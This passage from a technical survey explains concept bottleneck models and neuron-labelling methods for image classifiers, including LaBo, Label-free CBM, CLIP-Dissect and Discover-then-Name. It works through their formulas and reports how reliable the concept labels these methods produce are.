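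Because whole sentences make clumsy concepts, Yang and colleagues split 500 sentences by hand and trained T5, a smaller language model, to split the rest. A sentence about a brown hen with a white chest, for example, becomes "brown" and "white chest". They then removed the class names, because the concept "hen" doesn't explain how a classifier recognises a hen. They replaced each class name with a more general word, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" became "leaves of the flower". They deleted concepts that contained all the words of a class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot".

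Matching strings in this way misses other names for the same class. In the finished classifier, one of the three most heavily weighted concepts for the tiger lily was "scientific name is lilium columbianum". A scientific name isn't a visible feature of a flower, but CLIP may well have learned from captions which flower this one belongs to.

### How LaBo selects concepts

LaBo keeps a fixed number of concepts per class, usually 50. Let $S_y$ be all the candidates for class $y$ and $C_y$ the set to keep. The method looks for the set with the highest value of

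$$\mathcal{F}(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) \; + \; \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c)$$

The first sum measures discriminability, which is high for concepts that fit the images of a few classes much better than those of other classes. The second measures coverage, which is high if every candidate is similar to at least one of the concepts kept. Yang and colleagues set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trying several values on held-out images.

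To compute $D(c)$, LaBo first averages CLIP's similarity between the concept and the training images of each class, which gives $\mathrm{Sim}(y, c)$. It divides each average by the sum over all classes, so that the results add up to 1, and takes the negative entropy:

$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}(y, c)}{\sum_{y'} \mathrm{Sim}(y', c)}, \qquad D(c) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid c) \log p(y \mid c)$$

The value ranges from $-\log N$, for a concept equally similar to all $N$ classes, to 0, for a concept similar to only one class.

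Suppose there are three classes, badger, ant and hammer, and the concept "striped fur" has average similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 to them. The sum is 0.70, so the shares are 0.400, 0.314 and 0.286, and

$$D = -0.3665 - 0.3638 - 0.3579 \approx -1.088$$

A concept that fitted all three classes equally would score $-\log 3 \approx -1.099$, the worst possible score. "Striped fur" clearly fits badgers best, but its score is only about 1 percent of the way from there to the best possible score. CLIP's similarities tend to lie close together, and dividing by their sum keeps them close. If LaBo instead turned the three averages into probabilities as CLIP does, with a scaling factor of 100, the score would be about −0.02.

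Small differences can still rank the candidates usefully, and a large $\alpha$ magnifies those differences. But when the ranking depends on the second or third decimal place, it may also depend on which training images were averaged, especially if there is only one image per class.

Coverage prevents LaBo from keeping 50 versions of the same idea. The function $\phi$ is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for two concepts. Suppose the candidates are "striped fur", "black-and-white stripes" and "short legs". The two stripe concepts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with "short legs". If "striped fur" is the only concept kept, coverage is 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4. Adding "black-and-white stripes" raises coverage by only 0.1, while adding "short legs" raises it by 0.5.

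Had nothing been kept yet, "black-and-white stripes" would have contributed the full 2.4. This is an example of diminishing returns: a concept adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. Formally, if $A \subseteq B$ and $v$ is in neither, then

$$\mathcal{F}(A \cup \{v\}) - \mathcal{F}(A) \;\geq\; \mathcal{F}(B \cup \{v\}) - \mathcal{F}(B)$$

Functions with this property are called submodular. There are far too many possible sets of 50 to try them all, but for a submodular function it is enough to add the best concept at each step, because the result is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best possible value. (The guarantee also requires that adding a concept never lowers $\mathcal{F}$. Since $D$ is never positive, it can do so in the formula as written, but adding $\log N$ to every $D(c)$ solves this without changing which set is best.)

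The selection of concepts matters most when training data are scarce. With one training image per class, Yang and colleagues' classifiers averaged 63.0 percent accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 59.2 percent when the researchers picked candidate concepts at random. With all the training images, the figures were 85.7 and 85.1 percent.

### From concept scores to a class

LaBo needs no training to compute the concept scores. It places the selected concepts in one list, which for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has up to 50,000 entries, and the score of a concept is the dot product of its CLIP vector with the image's. The only part that learns is a matrix $W$ with a weight for every pair of class and concept. The predicted class is the one with the highest sum

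$$\sum_c \sigma(W)_{y,c} \; g_c(x)$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the concept score and $\sigma$ is a softmax, which makes all weights positive and makes groups of them add up to 1. The paper is inconsistent about which groups. According to its text, the softmax runs over the concepts, so that a class's score is a weighted average of concept scores. According to its formula, it runs over the classes, so that each concept divides a fixed amount of weight among them. On either reading no weight is negative, and a concept can count against a class only by favouring its rivals.

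LaBo bases the classifier's initial weights on GPT-3's descriptions of each class instead of setting them at random. If GPT-3 wrote a concept for a class and LaBo selected it, the weight between that concept and that class starts higher than the others. Training then corrects the weights using the images. This initialization helps most when there are few training images.

### Label-free CBM: prompts and filters

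Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also took their concepts from GPT-3 but changed nearly all the later steps. Their method, Label-free CBM, uses three prompts. The first asks for the features that matter most for recognising the class, the second for what usually surrounds it, and the third for broader categories that include it. Each prompt includes two worked examples, and GPT-3 answers it twice to reduce the effect of chance. For "scuba diver", the first prompt produced "flippers" and "a diving tank". Because of the second prompt, the classifier may learn to recognise a car partly by the petrol station behind it. For the bird dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first prompt.

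Five filters then shorten the list. The table shows what each removed from the 177 concepts that GPT-3 wrote for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Removes a concept if | Number removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| it is longer than 30 characters | 3 | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
| its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10 | "a horse", "truck driver" |
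| its similarity to another concept on the list is above 0.9 | 10 | "the ocean", because of "the sea" |
| CLIP's five highest scores for it average less than a cut-off | 7 | "a mechanic", "long legs" |
| the unit trained for it matches CLIP's scores too poorly | 5 | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" |

Similarity here combines the results of two text encoders, CLIP's own and one trained on sentences. The cut-off in the fourth row ranges from 0.25 to 0.28 depending on the dataset, because CLIP gives lower scores to low-resolution images. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error.

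The filters hardly affect accuracy, which was 86.3 percent with them and 86.6 without, but they change the explanations. Without filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". With filters, the concepts with the largest weights were four wheels and a steering wheel.

The fourth filter removed "legs" and "long legs" as absent from the CIFAR-10 images, even though many of them show horses and deer. The last two filters depend on CLIP's scores, so they can discard a plainly visible concept if its scores are low or inconsistent.

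### Turning CLIP-Dissect into a training target

LaBo's classifier always runs on CLIP, but Label-free CBM can be added to any trained image network, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the backbone. It leaves the backbone unchanged and adds a layer on top with one unit for each concept. The new units compute $W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the backbone's list of activations for an image $x$ and $W_c$ is a matrix trained to make each unit respond to its concept.

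The images have no concept labels, so CLIP's scores serve as the training target. As in CLIP-Dissect, the matrix $P$ holds these scores and the vector $q_i$ holds the responses of unit $i$. But here the column of $P$ is given, and training changes the unit until its responses match that column.

This requires a measure of similarity that varies smoothly with the activations, so that training can improve it in small steps. SoftWPMI, the best measure for CLIP-Dissect, does not. The plain cosine does, but irrelevant images distort it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore introduced the cubed cosine:

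$$\mathrm{sim}(t_i, q_i) = \frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,i}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_i^{\,3} \rVert_2 \; \lVert \bar{P}_{:,i}^{\,3} \rVert_2}$$

The bars mean that each list of numbers has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each number separately. Suppose a zebra photograph is 3 standard deviations above the mean on both the unit's list and the list of CLIP's scores for "striped", while an ordinary photograph is half a standard deviation above on both. In a plain cosine, the zebra contributes 9 to the product and the ordinary photograph 0.25, a ratio of 36. After cubing, they contribute 729 and about 0.016, a ratio of more than 46,000, so even thousands of ordinary photographs can no longer outweigh the zebra. On units whose meaning is known, the cubed cosine gave the right label 87 percent of the time, about eight percentage points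 less than SoftWPMI.

After training, a fifth filter drops every unit whose similarity to its target is below 0.45 on held-out images. A unit that passes agrees reasonably well with CLIP, so it may also repeat CLIP's mistakes.

### The sparse final layer

The last step learns a matrix $W_F$ of weights from concepts to classes, with the concept units fixed:

$$\min_{W_F,\, b_F} \; \sum_i L_{ce}\big(W_F f_c(x_i) + b_F,\; y_i\big) + \lambda R_\alpha(W_F)$$

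Here $f_c(x_i)$ are the activations of the concept units, $b_F$ is a constant for each class, and $L_{ce}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The term $R_\alpha$ penalises large weights. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, it is almost entirely the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights. The ImageNet model has about 4,500 concepts.

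Each concept contributes its weight times its standardised activation, so a person can then see why the model chose a class. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most. The absence of "a rosy breast" also counted in favour of the class, which LaBo could not represent directly because its weights are positive. Without the penalty, the ImageNet model is about two percentage points more accurate, but its ten largest contributions explain almost none of a decision.

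The explanations also depend on randomness in GPT-3's output. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new list of concepts for ImageNet, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but some of the concepts and weights in the explanations for the same images changed. Two similarly accurate classifiers can therefore produce different explanations for the same answer, and their accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

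### Whether the filters are needed

In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) argue that a different kind of classifier can do without filters. They asked GPT-3 for the useful visual attributes of each class and their values, then turned each pair into a concept, so "Size: Medium" became "medium size". Their classifier uses one concept at a time. At each step it picks the concept whose score should most reduce its uncertainty about the class, given the scores so far, and it stops when it is confident.

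Such a classifier should ignore a duplicate concept, because it adds no information. It should also ignore a concept that no image contains, because it can't help tell images apart. Chan and colleagues make a similar argument about class names. With 200 equally likely species, the answer to "Is it a blue jay?" is nearly always no, so the question yields only 0.045 bits of information, compared with a maximum of one bit for a yes-or-no question.

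The argument about class names is weaker than the other two. With ten classes, asking whether an image shows a particular class already yields 0.47 bits. Once the classifier has narrowed the choice to two species, no question is more informative than asking for one of them by name. Class names could therefore still enter late in the process, where they would replace the visual details that distinguish similar species.

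### Concepts that nobody can see

Label-free CBM's filters also miss some unsuitable concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found "loud music" among its concepts for images, and concept scores that did not match the picture. In *VLG-CBM*, they replace CLIP's scores with the output of an object detector, which must show where in the image it found each concept.

Srivastava and colleagues generate candidate concepts as in Label-free CBM, then give the detector, Grounding DINO, each training image with the concepts for its class. The detector draws boxes around what it finds and gives each box a confidence score. They discard boxes below a threshold, then discard every concept that has no box left in any image, which should remove "loud music". The remaining boxes become yes-or-no labels, and the concept units train on these labels instead of CLIP's scores. To make the training data more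 varied, Srivastava and colleagues also crop some images to a single box and label them only with that box's concept.

This gives better evidence that a concept is visible, but the labels still depend on the class. The detector receives only the concepts listed for the image's own class, so a visible red beak counts as absent if GPT-3 did not mention it for that species. The unit for "red beak" can then reduce its errors by learning which species have red beaks on their lists. Koh and colleagues' bird labels had much the same problem. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) handles unreliable labels differently, by estimating how uncertain each one is and using the estimate in training.

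### A bottleneck that the classifier can bypass

Better labels do not help if the final layer can ignore what the concepts mean. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that Label-free CBM applies two matrices in a row, and that two matrices in a row amount to one:

$$W_F \big( W_c f(x) \big) = (W_F W_c) f(x)$$

The ImageNet model has about 4,500 concepts but only 2,048 backbone activations. With so many concepts, a final layer without the sparsity penalty could undo the first matrix and classify from the backbone directly, whatever the concepts are called. Srivastava and colleagues prove that this holds even if the first matrix is random. Researchers call it leakage when concept scores carry information about the class that the named concepts do not contain.

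Tapli and colleagues compute the concept scores with two layers instead of one, and set negative numbers between the layers to zero. This step is not linear, so the whole computation no longer reduces to a single matrix applied to the backbone's output. The second layer and the final layer still merge into one, but they now take as input intermediate numbers that the model learned solely for predicting concept scores.

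They also propose a way to judge a list of concepts before training. It converts each image's CLIP-style scores into probabilities over the concepts and computes their entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out for each image, as expected if the list suits the data. LaBo's discriminability also uses entropy, but it measures how one concept is spread over the classes.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes the trained final layer. It trains one set of concept units on images, with labels from an object detector, and a second set on text, so that the name of a class also produces an activation for every concept. The model scores a class by setting negative activations to zero, multiplying the image's activation for each concept by the class name's, and adding up the largest products. A new class can be added by name, without further training.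 However, both sets of units are also trained to predict the correct class, so training still favours, to some extent, units that carry information their names do not suggest.

### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

All these methods decide on the concepts before checking whether the backbone can detect them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for about three million captioned images, using only the images. For a vector $a$, with $\phi$ now standing for the operation that sets negative numbers to zero, it computes

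$$\mathrm{SAE}(a) = W_D^{\top} \, \phi\big(W_E^{\top} a\big)$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{SAE}(a) - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \phi(W_E^{\top} a) \rVert_1$$

The first term pushes the output to match the input. The second penalises activity, so that only a few of the many sparse features respond to any one image. Each feature adds its own fixed vector to the output, in proportion to its activation. Rao and colleagues name each feature after the word closest to its vector, chosen from the 20,000 words that CLIP-Dissect uses. INSIGHT later refined this method. A sparse final layer then predicts the classes, and the same named features can be used for any dataset.

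The names still depend on the vocabulary. Two different features both got the name "bridges". When Rao and colleagues added more specific phrases, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they instead removed the word "bridges", the features became "prague" and "lisbon", cities that each have a well-known bridge of the matching type. Changing the names doesn't affect the features or the classifier's predictions, but it would give a reader a very different idea of what the classifier relies on.

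A general-purpose autoencoder has thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to a given task. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a few dozen with the help of a teacher, an ordinary classifier trained on the same backbone. At each step, it finds the inputs where a model built on the features chosen so far predicts the teacher's output worst, and the parts of those inputs that matter to the teacher but not yet to that model. It then adds the feature active in those parts that best accounts for the remaining error.

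Features enter the model in order, and during training it often receives only the first few, with the number varying at random. It therefore learns to predict from any number of features, so after training it can stop early on an easy image and use more of them on a hard one.

Naming comes last, when so few features remain that it is practical to test each name with generated or edited images instead of looking up the nearest word. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the result, since the classifier may be using a feature it should not, even if the feature's name is accurate. The method does not need CLIP as its backbone, and they applied it to text as well as images.

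### Doing without CLIP

Label-free CBM can use any backbone, but its concept units are trained to imitate CLIP. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object that this explains an existing classifier in terms of CLIP's measure of similarity, and may import CLIP's faults, such as its tendency to be misled by writing in a picture.

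They keep the classifier fixed and use an ordinary text encoder that has never processed an image. The encoder turns the phrase "an image of a {class}" into a vector $u_i$ for each class. A small network then learns to map the classifier's activations for an image to a vector $\tilde{f}$ in the same space. It trains by comparing the cosines $s_i$ between $\tilde{f}$ and the class vectors with the probabilities $o_i$ that the original classifier gives:

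$$L = -\sum_i o_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This needs images and class names, but no labels. Once images and text share a space, the score of any concept is the cosine between $\tilde{f}$ and the concept's vector. The weight from a concept to a class is the cosine between the concept and the class name, so the final layer needs no training either. If the rows of $C$ are the concept vectors and the rows of $U$ the class vectors, the scores for all classes are

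$$\tilde{f} \, C^{\top} C \, U^{\top}$$

Sammani and colleagues start from 20,000 common words and remove any that would reveal the answer. For "tiger shark", they remove "tiger", "shark" and "fish", along with synonyms and related species.

The method avoids CLIP's errors, but its small network learns only from class names and the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier labels an image "goldfish" with high confidence, the network will tend to place the image near the text vector for "goldfish", and so near those for "orange" and "fins", even if the fish is white. The scores may then reflect what people write about the class more than what the picture shows.

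### Captions instead of a list

Any fixed list of concepts may lack the one that matters, and scores with many decimal places allow leakage. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by replacing the concept scores with written descriptions.

1. A model that takes both images and text, Qwen3-VL, writes several captions for each image, usually five. The prompt contains a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and discourages naming the class.
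2. A program replaces any class name or group name that still appears with a neutral phrase such as "the object".
3. A text classifier learns to predict the class from the captions alone, and averages its scores over all the captions for an image.

The concepts come out at the end. For each caption, the method uses the classifier's gradients to propose phrases that may have mattered. It then erases each phrase and measures how far the score for the correct class falls:

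$$\Delta(w) = \max\big(0,\; z_y(\text{caption}) - z_y(\text{caption without } w)\big)$$

Phrases with similar meanings form a group, and the group's importance is the sum of these falls.

Qwen3-VL's captions could leak information about the species beyond what the photograph shows, although Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as free of leakage by construction. The classifier never receives the image, and Qwen3-VL does not adapt its captions to help the classifier. But Qwen3-VL may recognise a crow and mention black wings because crows have them, even if the wings aren't visible in the photograph. It may also describe some species in characteristic words that have nothing to do with their appearance, and the text classifier could learn to use those words.

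The explanation is also less direct than in LaBo or Label-free CBM, where the class score is a simple sum over concepts. Here a neural network processes the caption, and erasing one phrase at a time can miss phrases that matter only in combination or that repeat each other. Cagliyan and colleagues also acknowledge that because their system replaces the image classifier, it cannot explain one that is already in use.

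## Tests on neurons whose meaning is known

Most units in a network have no correct label to compare a proposed label with. The output neurons of a classifier are an exception. A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes ends in 1,000 neurons, one per class, and predicts the class whose neuron has the highest activation. Training pushes each neuron to respond only to its own class, so its correct label is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect by running it on these neurons as if their meaning were unknown and comparing its labels with the class names.

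A label is either right or wrong if the vocabulary contains the class names, but otherwise a near miss such as "seal" for "sea lion" should get some credit. Oikarinen and Weng therefore also used a sentence encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and computed the cosine similarity between the label's vector and the class name's.

### Results on output neurons

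CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 95 percent of ResNet-50's output neurons when it used the class names as its vocabulary and ImageNet's validation images for probing. Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. CLIP misclassifies about a quarter of individual ImageNet photographs, but each label draws on the 100 images that activate the neuron most, so mistakes about individual images tend to cancel out.

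The result depends heavily on the vocabulary:

| Method | Probing images | Vocabulary | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | ImageNet | none (free text) | 0.28 |
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
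| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | the 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

The last two rows differ only in the vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes have names of two or more words, which no list of single words can match, so many of the labels behind the 0.53 score may be as good as the list allows.

It is hard to know what a similarity of 0.3 means in practice, but a method can score close to that and still name most neurons incorrectly. Oikarinen and Weng's variant of CLIP-Dissect with the plain cosine scored 0.28 with the 20,000 common words, the same as MILAN and almost the same as Network Dissection, yet it named only 15.9 percent of the neurons correctly from the list of class names.

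The table is unfair to Network Dissection, though. Broden doesn't contain ImageNet's class names, so the method could not give an exact answer, and it also had to use different images. Oikarinen and Weng made a fairer comparison with a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. Broden contains the names of 267 of these classes, and for the neurons for those classes, both methods used Broden's images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58 percent correctly and Network Dissection 44 percent, even though only Network Dissection used the human annotations.

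The similarity measure mattered more than the choice between these two methods. On ResNet-50, all three alternatives to cosine similarity named at least 87 percent of the neurons correctly, and SoftWPMI did best.

### Probing without the right images

Oikarinen and Weng then replaced the ImageNet images with the training images of CIFAR-100, which are tiny pictures in 100 classes. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy fell from 95 to 46 percent, compared with 70.5 percent with Broden's images. SoftWPMI's advantage over WPMI grew, because WPMI's accuracy fell further, from 87 to 24 percent.

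CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect still correctly named 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons (39 percent) and 22 of the 59 bird-species neurons (37 percent). Both rates are not far below its accuracy for all classes.

CLIP-Dissect named the neuron for little blue herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The neuron may have been responding to something smooth and blue-grey near water, and CLIP must have placed those pictures relatively close to the words "little blue heron". The two networks were trained differently, yet they must give similar rankings of which non-herons are most like herons. It is impressive that their rankings match often enough to pick one name out of 1,000.

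But the same result shows how much CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP's associations. The same dolphins could activate a hidden unit that responds to smooth blue-grey shapes near water and has nothing to do with birds, and CLIP-Dissect could label that unit "heron" too. We know the label is right for the output neuron because that neuron was trained to indicate herons, but we couldn't tell the two cases apart from the probing images. CLIP-Dissect made this kind of mistake when it gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes. So I count the dog and bird results as evidence that CLIP-Dissect can make good use of poor images, but not as a reason to trust a label when none of the images that activate the unit show what the label names.

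### Different datasets, different labels

One can at least check whether a hidden unit's label stays the same when the dataset changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, an early language model, by looking at the ten sentences that most activate a neuron in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a dataset of questions on the website Quora were about what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

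Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But the annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which mix all the neurons, whereas Bau and colleagues had found far fewer concept detectors after randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet. A person's impression that the top examples share a theme therefore seems to be a much weaker test than overlap with annotated concepts.

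Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences for the same neuron come from different places.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic whether or not the direction stands for it.
- People see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found a pattern about 56 percent of the time and another about 92 percent.

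Some patterns held across datasets. For 1.9 percent of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or steadily less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. This would almost never happen by chance.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in an image model. They used Network Dissection to label the neurons of a network trained on Places365, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two of the datasets that make up Broden. Of the 123 neurons that passed the method's cut-off with both, about half got very different labels (60 in the main text, 69 in the full list in the appendix). One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another was labelled "tent" and "bus". Many of the remaining pairs differed only in wording, such as "plant" and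 "potted plant".

If a neuron responded to both horses and pool tables, both labels would be partly right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the cut-off of 0.04 for both concepts. I don't think this rules out polysemantic neurons, because IoU can't be high for a rare concept. The neuron's region is fixed at about 0.5 percent of all pixels, so a concept that covers only 0.01 percent, as horses might, can't score above 0.02, even if the neuron responds to every horse.

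The two collections differ a lot in what they show. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or animal on a bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well each collection represents the network's training data. They retrained the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the network's original predictions, and the retrained network matched 75.7 percent of them on ADE20k and 63.7 percent on Pascal.

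They recommend using probing images that resemble the training data. CLIP-Dissect's results on output neurons support this, since ImageNet images worked best. But such images also repeat the coincidences in the training data. If every horse in the training photographs comes with a printed caption, similar photographs can't show whether a unit responds to horses or to captions.

Labels can change even when the pictures look the same to a person. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the probing images, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This changed the labels of up to 28 percent of the neurons in the deeper layers of a place-recognition network.

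### What a guarantee can cover

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) ask how far a label chosen from a limited sample of images can be trusted. They treat the probing images as a random sample from a larger population. They call a label faithful if its similarity to the unit is high over the whole population, not just in the sample.

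Take the simplest measure of similarity, accuracy: the share of images on which "the unit is active" and "the concept is present" are both true or both false. Let $n$ be the number of images and $|C|$ the size of the vocabulary. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracy measured on the sample differs from the true accuracy, for every concept at once, by at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

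The size of the vocabulary matters because each additional word is another chance for a coincidence, but it appears inside a logarithm, so lengthening the list has little effect. The concept with the best score in the sample is then at most $2r$ worse than the truly best concept, because its score may be too high by up to $r$ while the best concept's score is too low by up to $r$.

With 50,000 images, 20,000 words and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.012, so the chosen label's accuracy is within 0.024 of the best. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 50 images and a concept is present in 50 different ones. The concept is useless as a label for the unit, but the two disagree on only 100 images, so the label's accuracy is 99.8 percent. This is within 0.024 of perfect accuracy, so the guarantee doesn't rule out choosing this label even when a perfect one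 is available.

IoU doesn't have this weakness, but its guarantee is much looser. Here $n$ counts only the images where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 100 such images, $r$ rises to 0.26. Mu and Andreas obtained average IoU scores below 0.1 for real units. Yan and colleagues also found in simulations that the ranking of measures changes with the concept's frequency. AUROC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without it, was among the quickest to settle for common concepts but did much worse than IoU for rare ones.

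Their second method measures stability by resampling the probing images with replacement and labelling the unit again, 100 times. The table shows how often each unit received its most frequent label, averaged over units.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

With a slightly different sample, a typical CLIP-Dissect label on ResNet-50 would have been a different word about a third of the time. Some of these changes are harmless, since synonyms count as different labels. Labels also depend on the number of images. With between 100 and 50,000 images, the labels for one unit included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and Yan and colleagues judged that the labels improved as images were added.

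They suggest reporting a set of labels instead of a single one, adding labels from most to least frequent until the set accounts for 95 of the 100 runs. If the right concept is outside this set, at least 95 runs must have missed it, which is very unlikely if each run usually finds it.

This argument requires that the right concept is in the vocabulary and that it scores higher than every other concept by a margin that is large compared with $r$. With 20,000 words, 100 relevant images and a lead of 0.1 in IoU, the formula gives no guarantee. The proof also treats the runs as independent, but they all reuse the same photographs, so if the original sample is misleading, most of the runs can give the wrong answer.

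Neither guarantee covers a change from ADE20k to Pascal, because the two datasets are samples from different populations. They also don't cover errors in the concept scores. If CLIP gives blue pictures high scores for "underwater", a unit that detects blue can be labelled "underwater" in all 100 runs.

### From output neurons to hidden ones

People mostly want labels for hidden units, and a method that does well on output neurons may do worse on them. Training gives an output neuron a meaning that fits in a short phrase, but a hidden unit may have no such meaning. Bouanani and colleagues note that in the work on FALCON, only about 20 percent of neurons met the criteria for being explainable. In the 95 percent test, the right label was also always on the list, but for hidden units it may well be missing. In *LINE*, up to 44 percent of labels came from the language model rather than the starting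 list.

Looking only at the strongest activations is also safer for output neurons than for hidden ones, because the network predicts the class whose output neuron has the highest activation. A hidden neuron also passes its weaker activations on to later layers. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that produce weaker activations are often very different from those that produce the highest ones.

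Oikarinen and Weng tuned WPMI's settings, including its 28 top images, on the output neurons of ResNet-50, so its 87 percent is not a result on new data. They also preferred SoftWPMI to the other measures because of the comparison on these neurons. The settings may suit hidden units less well. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so a cut-off of 28 or 100 images is about right for an output neuron, but a unit for the colour blue might have thousands of good examples.

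Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, compared the two kinds of neuron directly. For ResNet-50's output neurons, they scored each label by its similarity to the class name, as before. For neurons in the layer just below, they generated pictures of each label and counted how many activated the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the probing images did. The methods they tested included WWW, which also uses CLIP, and their own method, SIEVE.

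| Method | Output neurons: similarity to class name | Hidden units: pictures that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 0.22 | 46% |
| MILAN | 0.31 | 46% |
| Network Dissection | 0.33 | 45% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.44 | 51% |
| WWW | 0.45 | 50% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 | 58% |
| SIEVE | 0.45 | 86% |

SIEVE's 86 percent isn't comparable with the other scores. SIEVE leaves out units without a clear preference, then discards labels that score below average on this same test and averages the remaining scores. Without discarding those labels, it scored 73 percent.

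In the other six rows, the three methods that did worst on output neurons also did worst on hidden units, so the output test detects large differences in quality. But it misses smaller ones. CLIP-Dissect and WWW tie on output neurons and are eight points apart on hidden units. Network Dissection clearly beats FALCON on output neurons but has no advantage on hidden units.

Oikarinen and Weng also used the class names to test the labels of hidden units. For each image, they took the unit in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's prediction, and guessed the class whose name was most similar to that unit's label. With CLIP-Dissect's labels, the guess was right for 10.3 percent of images, compared with 3.4 percent for Network Dissection and 2.3 percent for MILAN. Even perfect labels would often give the wrong class, because a unit for grass can contribute most to a prediction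 of sheep, so the ranking of the three methods is more useful than the percentages.

They also compared the label of every unit in that layer with every class name. Units with larger weights to an output neuron tended to have labels more similar to that neuron's class name. The correlation was only 0.12 over all two million weights but rose to 0.26 among the 50,000 largest. CLIP-Dissect doesn't use these weights, so the correlation is independent evidence that its labels for hidden units contain some information, though it can't show which individual labels are right.

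## Human ratings and practical uses of concept labels

The most common way to check a hidden unit's label is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and Weng did this for 500 randomly chosen units, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. Two evaluators looked at the ten most activating images for each unit and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". "Maybe" meant that the label suited three to six of the images, or that it suited most of them but was too generic or slightly off.

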